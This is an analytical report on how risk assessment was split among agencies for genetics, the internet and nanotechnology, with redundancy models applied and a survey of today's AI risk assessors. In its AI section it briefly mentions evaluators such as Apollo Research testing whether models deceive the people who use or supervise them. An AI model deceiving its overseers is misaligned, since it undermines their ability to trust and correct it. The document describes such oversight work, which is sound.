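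GAO nevertheless judged coordination "generally effective". The working group met often, its members shared information and jointly paid for some studies, and every official GAO spoke to was satisfied with it. These officials were judging their own group, but the finding is plausible, because a committee can keep agencies well informed about each other's work without having the power to change it. Maynard wanted a new group with authority to set the research agenda and ensure that agencies had the money to carry it out. GAO thought such central direction would be hard to fit into the way the United States funds science.

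More money helped less than one might expect. Reported spending on risk research rose to $90 million by 2010, about 5 per cent of the nanotechnology total, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). But for 18 per cent of the projects it reviewed, GAO could not tell whether risk was the main subject, much the same problem it had reported four years earlier. The government's plans still had no targets or deadlines for judging progress.

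Scientists published 791 papers on the safety of engineered nanomaterials in 2009, up from 179 in 2005. Experts also wrote many lists of the research still needed. The federal working group named 75 research needs in 2006 and cut them to 25 priorities a year later. A British institute found 71 gaps in 2009, and a series of international workshops produced a list of 46 needs. The National Research Council thought the experts had generally known which short-term questions mattered, but they lacked a plan for answering them in time for regulators and companies to use the results.

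The European Union also spent little of its nanotechnology research money on environmental, health and safety research. Hansen and Gee (2014), in *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies*, calculated the share at 2.3 per cent. They asked whether funders had chosen such low shares or whether the shares had emerged from a decentralised system for which nobody was responsible, but did not test either explanation. The Netherlands reportedly spent 15 per cent, which suggests that a government can choose a much higher share. Hansen and Gee put the European share for information and communication technology far lower, at 0.09 per cent.

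### Why few companies reported what they made

Regulators need to know what companies are making, and in what quantities, to decide which hazards matter most. Britain, the United States and Australia asked companies to report this voluntarily. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, calls the results "at best underwhelming". The British scheme ran for two years and received 13 submissions. The American scheme, which ended in 2009, drew responses from 31 organisations.

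For comparison, one database listed about 1,100 American companies that specialised in nanotechnology in 2010. Many of these may have had nothing to report, but the response was still tiny. Companies gained little by taking part in the schemes and faced no penalty for staying silent. Those that took part had to collect technical data and hand over information that might interest competitors or prompt a regulator to ask for more.

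American companies had behaved differently in the 1970s, when they followed the voluntary rules on gene splicing. Those rules set out how to do work that many people already feared, and stricter laws seemed possible at the time. The nanotechnology schemes were only requests for information, and the public knew little about the subject. France and California later made reporting compulsory.

The lack of reports left regulators guessing. One estimate put world production of carbon nanotubes at about 900 tonnes in 2003, and another put nanotubes and similar nanoscale fibres together at only 65 tonnes three years later. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies listed 1,317 consumer products by March 2011, but the list relied on companies' own claims and did not show how much nanomaterial each product contained.

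Existing chemical law did not fill the gap. American regulators identified a chemical by its molecular structure, so they treated nanoscale silver as ordinary silver, which was already on the approved list. If a nanomaterial counted as new, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that the material might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order safety tests, but it needed those tests to show this. European law put more of the burden on companies but left it unclear whether a nanomaterial was a separate substance, so one group of manufacturers prepared data on carbon nanotubes as a new substance while another treated them as a form of graphite.

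Toxicologists had shown that size and shape could make a material more dangerous, but the main chemical laws gave regulators little chance to act on the finding. The European Union's 2009 cosmetics law was an early exception, requiring companies to label nanomaterials and assess their safety.

### How nanotechnology scored on the "late lessons"

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a study that drew twelve lessons from 14 past hazards, including asbestos and mad cow disease, where governments had ignored early warnings. A group including Steffen Foss Hansen and Andrew Maynard applied these lessons to nanotechnology in a 2008 article. In a 2013 chapter, they updated that work and scored 15 European laws and scientific reports written for European policymakers. A document got one mark for mentioning a lesson, two for discussing it in detail and three for proposing a strategy, and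 none got three marks for any lesson.

| Lesson | Documents with any mark, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Admit ignorance and uncertainty | 15 |
| Monitor health and the environment over the long term | 13 |
| Look for blind spots in the science | 12 |
| Act on reasonable concern without waiting for full proof | 9 |
| Examine claimed benefits as well as risks | 5 |
| Reduce obstacles between disciplines | 4 |
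| Allow for real working conditions | 4 |
| Consider the values of different social groups | 4 |
| Reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action | 3 |
| Use the knowledge of workers and other non-specialists | 3 |
| Keep regulators independent | 2 |
| Compare alternative ways to meet the same need | 0 |

Almost every document stated that scientists knew too little, and most called for more research. Very few discussed whether the institutions themselves would prevent people from learning or acting. Hansen and colleagues give the example of doctors who looked for the immediate effects of radiation and asbestos and missed diseases that took decades to appear. They see the American regulators' reliance on molecular structure as the same kind of mistake, because chemists had designed the system and it recognised only chemical differences.

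Critics also fault the NNI for promoting nanotechnology while overseeing research into its dangers. The Academy's panel had complained in 1969 about bodies that combined promotion with oversight, and the National Research Council wanted the two to have separate management and budgets in nanotechnology. It is hard to show that promotion caused particular hazards to go unstudied. Still, an office whose success depends on a growing industry has less reason to push for research that might alarm the industry's customers.

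The scores are a rough guide. The authors judged the documents themselves, and one author was the government's best-known critic on spending. The scores also cover only what a document discussed, not what anyone did afterwards. The authors thought that governments had responded better than they had to earlier technologies, by asking about health and the environment sooner, but that action was slow and patchy.

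### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

The earliest fears about nanotechnology were about self-copying machines rather than particles in sunscreen. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects by putting molecules together in chosen positions. He warned that if such machines could also copy themselves, they might multiply out of control and consume living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in a 2000 magazine article.

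Most official assessors set aside the idea of self-copying machines that could handle individual atoms. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that such machines were impossible because their mechanical fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they picked up. In 2004, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone knew how to build one. Maynard gave the subject one sentence in his 2006 report, calling grey goo a "science-fiction fantasy". He wanted money for research on materials that people were already breathing and eating.

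Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design he had never proposed. Living cells already build complicated structures from molecules without tiny fingers, so molecular machines are clearly possible in some form. Smalley answered that cells do this in water and with a limited range of materials, which would rule out much of what Drexler hoped to make. In 2004 Drexler also argued that a molecular factory would not need to copy itself. He said people should worry more about deliberate misuse, such as making weapons cheaply, a concern that ridiculing grey goo does not address.

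The 2003 Act called for a review of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do, and recommended experiments that might settle the question.

The assessors had a strong case for spending little on the hazards of a machine that nobody could design, since there was nothing to test. They had less reason to ignore it completely, because an occasional review of the science would have cost very little and could have warned them if the machine started to look feasible. We can learn little about fragmentation from this omission. Most of the assessors knew about the idea and agreed that it did not deserve their time, so a single body with the same experts would probably have made the same decision.

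### What the research found, and whether anyone was harmed

Later studies supported some of the early concerns about particles. In 1990 toxicologists had found that titanium dioxide particles about 30 nanometres across caused much more inflammation in rats' lungs than larger ones. A 1995 study found lung tumours in rats that had breathed very fine titanium dioxide for a long time, and in 2011 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health classed these very fine particles as a potential cause of cancer in workers exposed to them.

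Carbon nanotubes worried people because some look like asbestos fibres. In 2008 researchers put several kinds into the body cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and tissue damage similar to that from long asbestos fibres, but short ones did not. Hansen and colleagues report that manufacturers' own inhalation studies in animals found lung damage. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but did not have enough evidence to classify the others.

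The findings on silver were less clear. Nanoscale silver can harm algae at a few millionths of a gram per litre, and it washes out of treated clothes. But silver is toxic to water life even when it isn't nanoscale, and researchers could not always tell whether the particles or the dissolved metal had done the damage.

There is little evidence that nanomaterials have made people ill. In 2006 a German company recalled a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano after users had trouble breathing and some went to hospital. The spray later appeared to contain no nanoparticles, though nobody had checked before it went on sale. In 2009 Chinese doctors reported that seven women had developed serious lung disease after working with a paint that contained nanoparticles, and that two had died. Their workshop had almost no ventilation, and other specialists thought chemical fumes might explain the illness.

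Maynard wrote in 2006 that there was no well-documented case of harm from engineered nanomaterials, but that nobody had set up the monitoring needed to find one. The missing production data made such monitoring harder, because doctors cannot follow exposed workers without knowing where the materials are. Cancers caused by asbestos often take more than thirty years to appear, so if long nanotubes have similar effects in people, it may still be too early to see them.

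The neglect of the gut had a more definite consequence. While researchers concentrated on the lungs, millions of people were eating titanium dioxide, a white food colouring that consists partly of nanoparticles and had been in use for decades. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority decided that it could no longer consider the colouring safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The European Union banned it from food the following year, though nobody has shown that it made anyone ill.

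## Did the division of work cause the gaps?

A single body responsible for nanotechnology might have noticed that hardly anyone was studying swallowed particles, but it would probably have ignored molecular manufacturing, as most experts did. Most of the other gaps in genetics, the internet and nanotechnology had several causes.

| Technology | Gap | Kind | Who might have covered it | What else explains it |
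|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Engineering of human beings | Remit | A national ethics commission, first proposed in the 1960s | The Asilomar organisers wanted quick agreement on safety |
| Genetics | Biological weapons | Remit | A body reviewing research for possible misuse | A treaty seemed to have settled the matter |
| Genetics | Genetic discrimination | Remit, then hand-over | A national commission on genetics | Congress took until 2008 to legislate |
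| Genetics | Release of engineered organisms | Research | The Environmental Protection Agency, with ecologists | Biologists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors |
| Genetics | IVF research in the United States | Time, then research | The Ethics Advisory Board | Abortion politics |
| Genetics | Combined effects of GM crops in Britain | Remit | A body above the product committees | Field trials are slow and expensive |
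| Internet | Personal data held by companies | Hand-over | Congress | Congress adopted only part of the advice it received |
| Internet | Insecure software | Hand-over | The proposed Information Security Foundation | Buyers could not recognise secure products, so makers did not pay for security |
| Internet | False information and harm to children on platforms | Research | The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or the European ethics group | The platforms did not exist yet |
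| Nanotechnology | Swallowed particles | Research | The Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration | Lung specialists were more active |
| Nanotechnology | Nanoscale forms of approved chemicals | Hand-over | The Environmental Protection Agency | Chemical law recognised only molecular structure |
| Nanotechnology | Molecular manufacturing | Research | The National Research Council | Most experts thought it impossible or remote |

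Four of the twelve are gaps in remit, the most direct evidence of fragmentation, and all four come from genetics. The true number may be higher, because a hazard that nobody is assigned to look for is also unlikely to be recorded. The table leaves out the hazards that assessors did catch while dividing the work, so it cannot show how often that division fails.

Dividing the work caused a gap if a single responsible body, with the same experts, money and political masters, would have examined the hazard sooner. We can't test this directly for the 1970s, but the historical record helps. If someone described the hazard early, ignorance cannot be the main explanation. If somebody closed or overruled a body that already had the job, politics is a better explanation. The best evidence that fragmentation caused a gap is that the gap closes soon after a body gets the job, without any new science,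 and reopens when that body disappears.

### Effects that nobody could foresee

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that would produce gaps under any division of work. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to choose the right changes. The effects become clear once the technology is in wide use, but by then companies and customers depend on it and resist control.

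*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the strictest version of this dilemma, because industrial countries have controlled many of the risks of new technologies. People can understand a risk without fully understanding the technology behind it. For example, a new factory process may give off a pollutant whose effects chemists already know.

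According to the article, societies have managed risks best when they already knew how the harm came about, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in aviation, or when the risk came from research rather than from products in use. They have struggled with new kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies that are loose sets of general abilities.

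This explains some of the differences between the three technologies. The danger of gene-splicing lay in the laboratory research itself, and rules for that research followed almost at once. Toxicologists already knew that fine dust and asbestos fibres damage the lungs, so they could guess that some nanomaterials might do the same. The harms of social media depended on how millions of people would behave on services that nobody had yet built. Collingridge's dilemma explains the gap in foresight about social media better than fragmentation does.

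The dilemma does not explain why assessors neglected human genetic engineering, biological weapons or swallowed nanoparticles, since people had pointed out all three. It only partly explains the gap over engineered organisms in the environment. Biologists knew little about the subject in 1975, but the Asilomar organisers could not assign the necessary research, and some ignorance results from how governments divide research.

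### Vetoes, commercial interests and ignored warnings

Politics explains most of the American gap in IVF research. Fragmentation played little part, because a board with the right remit existed until the health department closed it. Embryo research was also controversial in Britain, but it went ahead there under a licensing authority.

Some officials had reasons to leave computer security weak, so the National Security Agency's focus on secrecy may not have come only from a narrow remit. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) describes how American agencies tried to restrict public access to strong encryption because it would make communications harder to monitor. From the early 1990s, the agencies promoted "backdoors" into encryption systems. Merging the civilian and military security bodies would not have removed this motive, and might have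 given it more influence.

Commercial interest is harder to separate from fragmentation, because a government can divide the work to suit an industry. When the Reagan administration divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies in 1986, one of its main aims was to avoid rules that might "impair the competitiveness" of the new industry. Lin sees the arrangement as a patchwork meant to deflect demands for a new law. Lin wrote in 2011 that the Food and Drug Administration did not review plants engineered to make industrial chemicals or consider the environmental risks of growing engineered crops. Both limits followed from the agency's narrow authority over food.

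The agency also let producers decide for themselves whether a substance added to food by genetic modification was "generally recognized as safe", and did not require them to report the decision. This weakness lay within one agency's remit, so a single biotechnology regulator with the same attitude to industry would probably have had it too.

Commercial pressure has more influence when the facts are uncertain. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows exactly how many fish boats can safely take, political pressure leads officials to allow a larger catch. Makers of nanomaterials had a similar advantage because they held production data that regulators lacked and mostly did not share it. If the compulsory reporting laws in France and California bring in the missing data, the obstacle was the companies' incentives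 rather than the number of regulators.

In other cases, assessors gave a clear warning, but the people who received it did little. Congress had advice about company databases in 1973 and about insecure software in 1991. Fragmentation is a poor explanation for these failures, because the warnings reached a body with the power to act.

Officials sometimes defend inaction by pointing to past false alarms. A review in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had singled out as false alarms and confirmed only four. This suggests that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, though it does not show how often warnings in general are right, since critics chose the cases.

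### Which gaps fragmentation still explains

The clearest case is the gap in work on the combined effects of GM crops in Britain. People had known about the gap since at least 1994, and nobody had forbidden such work. The gap narrowed with the field trials and a commission that took a wider view, then reopened when the commission closed.

The gap concerning swallowed nanoparticles is nearly as clear a case. It remained after reported spending on nanotechnology risks more than doubled, so a lack of money was probably not the main cause.

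Fragmentation explains part of the delay in addressing human genetic engineering and biological weapons. The Asilomar organisers excluded both topics, and whatever their reasons, the omissions lasted because nobody else was responsible for addressing them. Human genetic engineering got attention once the President's Commission existed and could choose its own topics.

The division of work also slowed progress on genetic discrimination, computer security and the release of engineered organisms, though slow legislation or a lack of knowledge mattered at least as much. The division therefore contributed to about half of the twelve gaps, but was probably the main cause of only two.

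### Landau's case for overlap

A single assessor would not necessarily have done better. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication, which administrators usually treat as waste, protects organisations from their own mistakes. The article opens with an emergency landing Landau had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to land safely after a problem with the rudder.

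Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the method as feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes a simpler example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, a car with separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits will both fail one time in 100, and three will all fail one time in 1,000. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's summary that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability".

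Overlap also helps people find their mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau wrote that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Similarly, the flaws in the American government's figure for nanotechnology risk research became clear only after outsiders and the congressional auditors had checked the projects themselves.

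Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, warned that drives for efficiency remove this protection. Their example was Chrysler, which had copied the Japanese practice of keeping no stock of spare parts. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to look for the failures that could ruin a programme, and managers to add backups only at those points.

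### A worked example

Suppose three assessors each look for all the hazards of a new technology. Each catches 60 per cent of the hazards it looks for, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss a given hazard is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, so together they would miss 6.4 per cent. One assessor working alone would miss 40 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of the hazards lie outside all three remits. The assessors miss all of these, plus 6.4 per cent of the rest. That makes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.064), or about 25 per cent of all hazards.

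| Arrangement | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| One assessor that covers everything | 40% |
| Three that all cover everything | 6.4% |
| Three, with the same fifth outside every remit | 25.1% |
| Four, with the same fifth outside every remit | 22.0% |
| Three, after one of them takes on the missing fifth | 13.1% |
| Three that share out four-fifths without overlap and leave a fifth uncovered | 52% |

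Adding a fourth assessor with the same limits reduces the share of hazards missed by only three percentage points, and adding more could never bring it below 20 per cent. Widening one assessor's remit reduces it by twelve points. An assessor with more to cover might do each part less well, but the change would still help as long as that assessor caught more than about 23 per cent of the hazards.

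The last row is closest to how governments often work, because they tend to give each body its own subject. At most one body then examines each hazard, and the three together do worse than a single assessor that covers everything. Specialists should catch more in their own fields than a generalist would, but in this example they would have to catch 75 per cent to match the single assessor.

Assessors can also share a blind spot when their remits cover every hazard. Suppose all three have such remits and each still catches 60 per cent of hazards, but their training leaves them all unable to recognise the same fifth. Each must then catch three-quarters of the rest. Together they miss about 21 per cent of hazards, more than three times as many as independent assessors would, and widening their remits would not help.

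These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every hazard as equally serious and equally hard to find. In practice, a hazard that one assessor misses is often hard for the others to find too. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which become more common as assessors are added. If each assessor wrongly flags a harmless feature as hazardous one time in ten, at least one of the three will do so 27 per cent of the time.

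Detection is also only one step in dealing with a hazard. If the responsible ministry acts on half the warnings it receives, going from one assessor to three complete ones raises the share of hazards it deals with from 30 to 47 per cent, and adding more assessors could never raise it above 50. A process with many steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. Acquisition Talk calculates that a production line with 100 steps, each working 99 per cent of the time, succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time.

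### When checkers fail together

Engineers have often overestimated how independent their backups are. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 failed over the Indian Ocean because the plane had flown through volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The industry had thought the failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The pilots restarted the engines after the plane dropped out of the ash cloud.

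The usual remedy is to have separate teams design the backups, but this works only partly. Downer notes that teams with similar professional backgrounds, given similar descriptions of a problem, tend to produce similar designs. Experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical ones, though less safe than multiplying their failure rates would imply. It helps more if the backups use different information. US Navy navigators, for instance, compare a ship's satellite position with its bearings from landmarks.

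Assessment bodies could do something similar. Animal tests, medical records of exposed workers and river samples are unlikely to mislead people in the same way, but three panels of toxicologists reading the same studies may well make the same mistake. In the early 1990s, a second committee of network engineers would probably have shared the existing committee's fear of closed networks and its lack of interest in false information.

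People also differ from engines in knowing that they have backups. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that extra guards could backfire in three ways. A new guard might cause a failure that disabled the whole system, for instance by helping the attackers. Managers who felt safer might take more risks. Guards might also do less because each expected the others to make up for it, which Sagan called "social shirking".

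Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft that year. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, and more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft without noticing. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable because of free-riding, even with an unlimited budget.

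Neither the argument nor the model shows how often this happens. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force's peak effectiveness is much higher and it never collapses. With a 5 per cent reduction, the force becomes almost perfectly effective.

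No public data existed to choose between these versions, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo. In the worked example, only severe shirking would cancel the benefit of overlap. If three assessors with complete remits each caught 40 per cent of hazards instead of 60, together they would miss about 22 per cent, while one careful assessor would miss 40 per cent. The single assessor would do better only if the three each caught less than about 26 per cent.

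In the three histories, funders relied more visibly than assessors on other bodies doing similar work. Congress diverted the Ethics Advisory Board's money because a new commission seemed to duplicate the board's work, and it justified closing OTA by saying that other agencies did similar studies.

### Why calls for coordination changed little

In 2001 the European Environment Agency asked governments to find and reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action. In a 2013 study, it reported less progress on this than on some of its other lessons. Political and scientific "bureaucratic silos" did not seem to have disappeared, despite frequent calls for departments to coordinate. This judgement was cautious, and the agency did not support it with measurements. Its list of the main barriers to timely action included short political and financial horizons, vested interests and institutions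 that favour the status quo, but did not include silos as a separate item.

Calls for coordination are easy to make because they usually leave each department's budget and powers unchanged, but that also limits what they can achieve. For example, the American working group on nanotechnology risks could not make any agency study the risks to the gut.

### When division is harmless, useful or harmful

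Dividing the work does little harm when people can judge the parts separately and somebody is responsible for anything left over. Laboratory airflow has almost nothing to do with an insurer's use of genetic tests, so engineers and lawyers can study them independently. Neither group needs to supervise the other, but someone has to notice questions that neither group covers.

Dividing the work is useful when remits overlap and the assessors use different evidence. The assessors also need to publish their findings separately, so that outsiders can see where they disagree, and somebody with power has to respond. If nobody has to respond, governments may pay several times for warnings that go unused.

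Dividing the work is most harmful when a hazard arises from a combination that no single body is responsible for assessing, such as a GM crop and the weedkiller farmers use on it, and nobody has both the duty to look for such combinations and the power to have them studied. The damage is likely to be greatest when the effects are slow, because years may pass before illness or a decline in wildlife reveals what the assessors missed.

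## Who assesses AI risk now, and how is the work divided?

No single body is responsible for assessing the consequences of AI. Most bodies that examine part of the subject concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. One model can write software, tutor a child and draft a contract, so its effects concern many ministries at once.

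| Assessor | What it examines | Access to models | What follows from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Mainly dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Often before release, if the company agrees | Advice to governments and companies |
| EU AI Office | Whether companies meet their duties under the AI Act | Can demand documents and access | Can fine a company or restrict a model |
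| AI companies | The dangers listed in their own policies | Complete | The company decides |
| Independent evaluators | Usually one type of danger | Whatever the company allows | The company may fix the problem |
| Campaign and rating groups | Companies' policies and conduct | Mostly public documents | Publicity |
| International panels | Research on AI in general | Mostly published evidence | Nobody has to respond |
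| Academies, ethics councils and parliamentary offices | Questions from governments and legislators, or their own | Mostly published evidence and interviews | Usually nobody has to respond |

### Government institutes

Britain announced the first AI safety institute in November 2023. The institute, usually known as AISI, grew out of a task force to which the government had given £100 million, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes AISI's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By then its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems and researched cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, among other subjects.

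In February 2025 the government changed the "S" in AISI from "Safety" to "Security" and announced that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were able to narrow the remit with an announcement because no act of Parliament had defined it. The institute's researchers still study some social questions, such as how well AI persuades people and whether users become emotionally dependent on it.

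The American institute opened in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for it that year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department made it the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the same office now assesses the industry and defends its interests abroad.

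The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as their starting date. In 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff. Some of them promote European AI research and industry, so the Office combines promotion with oversight, a mix of roles that the Academy's panel criticised in 1969.

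Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Canada followed in November with C$50 million over five years, and South Korea and Singapore have institutes too. These four institutes mostly do research, write guidance and take part in joint tests. China relies more on its regulators, which require companies to assess and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. It also has research bodies that test models, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

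Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, members have jointly tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. These should make the institutes' results easier to compare, but the network cannot assign a neglected hazard to any member.

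### Companies as their own assessors

AI companies know the most about their own models and do most of the testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise that if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it would release the model only with strong filters and tighter security.

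These documents started as voluntary promises, but laws now refer to them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Companies still write the frameworks themselves, so they have a large say in the rules they are held to.

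*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison, and it scored the twelve frameworks then available. Six other companies that had made the Seoul promise had not published one. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

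Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that many of the missing commitments are feasible. The gap between the combined best provisions and the median was widest in the rules for making and checking decisions, at 75 per cent against 20. Only Anthropic described a post resembling a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

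The frameworks did worst on hazards that nobody has identified yet. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent for commitments to look for new kinds of risk, because the frameworks start from a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Many promises also left the company free to decide later, with phrases like "may consider". Several companies compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, which could let standards slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

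These scores rate documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third. Some low scores reflect the standard used, which draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score applies to the earlier version.

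### Outside evaluators and graders

Several independent groups test models directly, and most specialise. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Apollo Research, founded in London, checks whether models deceive the people using or supervising them. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, and the security company Irregular tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

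Specialisation helps each group build skill in a difficult field. It also gives companies some control over which dangers outsiders examine before a model's release, because the companies choose which groups to invite, such as a biology group or a cybersecurity group. When a problem doesn't fit any group's specialty, such as a model's effect on how children learn, companies have no obvious evaluator to invite.

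Campaign and rating groups examine the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas. AI Lab Watch has published another scorecard. Graders can disagree sharply. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent. Stelling and colleagues graded Meta's framework, which contained fairly specific commitments, while AI Lab Watch considered much more than the framework.

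### International panels and the older institutions

The International AI Safety Report came out of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of experts who write it. They review the published evidence on general-purpose AI and do not recommend particular policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

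The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. Its forty members examine the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first meeting of a related dialogue on AI in Geneva the same month. Because its subject is broad, the panel comes closest to being responsible for AI risk assessment as a whole, but it has no laboratory or authority over companies, and governments do not have to act on its findings.

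A third group produces the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU AI Office and several large AI companies. The Singapore Consensus covers child safety and mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which points to a failure to use knowledge rather than to produce it.

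These groups share many people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee in Singapore. Two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the company frameworks contributed to the Singapore document and to the World Internet Conference's report. This overlap spreads knowledge quickly between bodies with no formal connection, but it also makes agreement among their reports weaker evidence.

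The older kinds of assessor also study AI and are more interested in its social effects. The German Ethics Council published an opinion in 2023 on what AI might do to medicine, schools, public debate and public administration. The technology assessment office of the German parliament reported on ChatGPT the same year. The US National Academies produced a study of AI and the future of work in 2024. In 2025 GAO examined the effects of generative AI on people and the environment. It found that companies disclosed too little about their energy and water use for anyone to estimate the environmental effects well.

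Bodies like these can ask broad questions because they don't need early access to a model. Their studies usually cover AI in general and come out after the products are on sale, so they rarely affect the release of a particular model.

### Who can refuse a test, and who pays?

In Britain and the United States, AI companies normally decide whether a government institute may test their models before release. The institutes work through voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. A company can agree to testing but keep some control by limiting the time available or providing a version of the model that differs from the one it will sell.

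Companies are less free to refuse under European law, because the AI Office can fine them for denying it access. The code of practice also generally commits its signatories to bring in independent evaluators for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Some private evaluators charge the companies whose models they test, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. METR has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. Evaluators that don't charge a company still need its goodwill to get access to its next model.

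The arrangement for AI in medical devices is stronger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated accountability as strong in the US Food and Drug Administration's system for devices that use it. The maker of a program that reads X-rays, for example, must give the agency evidence that the program is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can later recall the device or withdraw its permission. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, none of which used generative AI.

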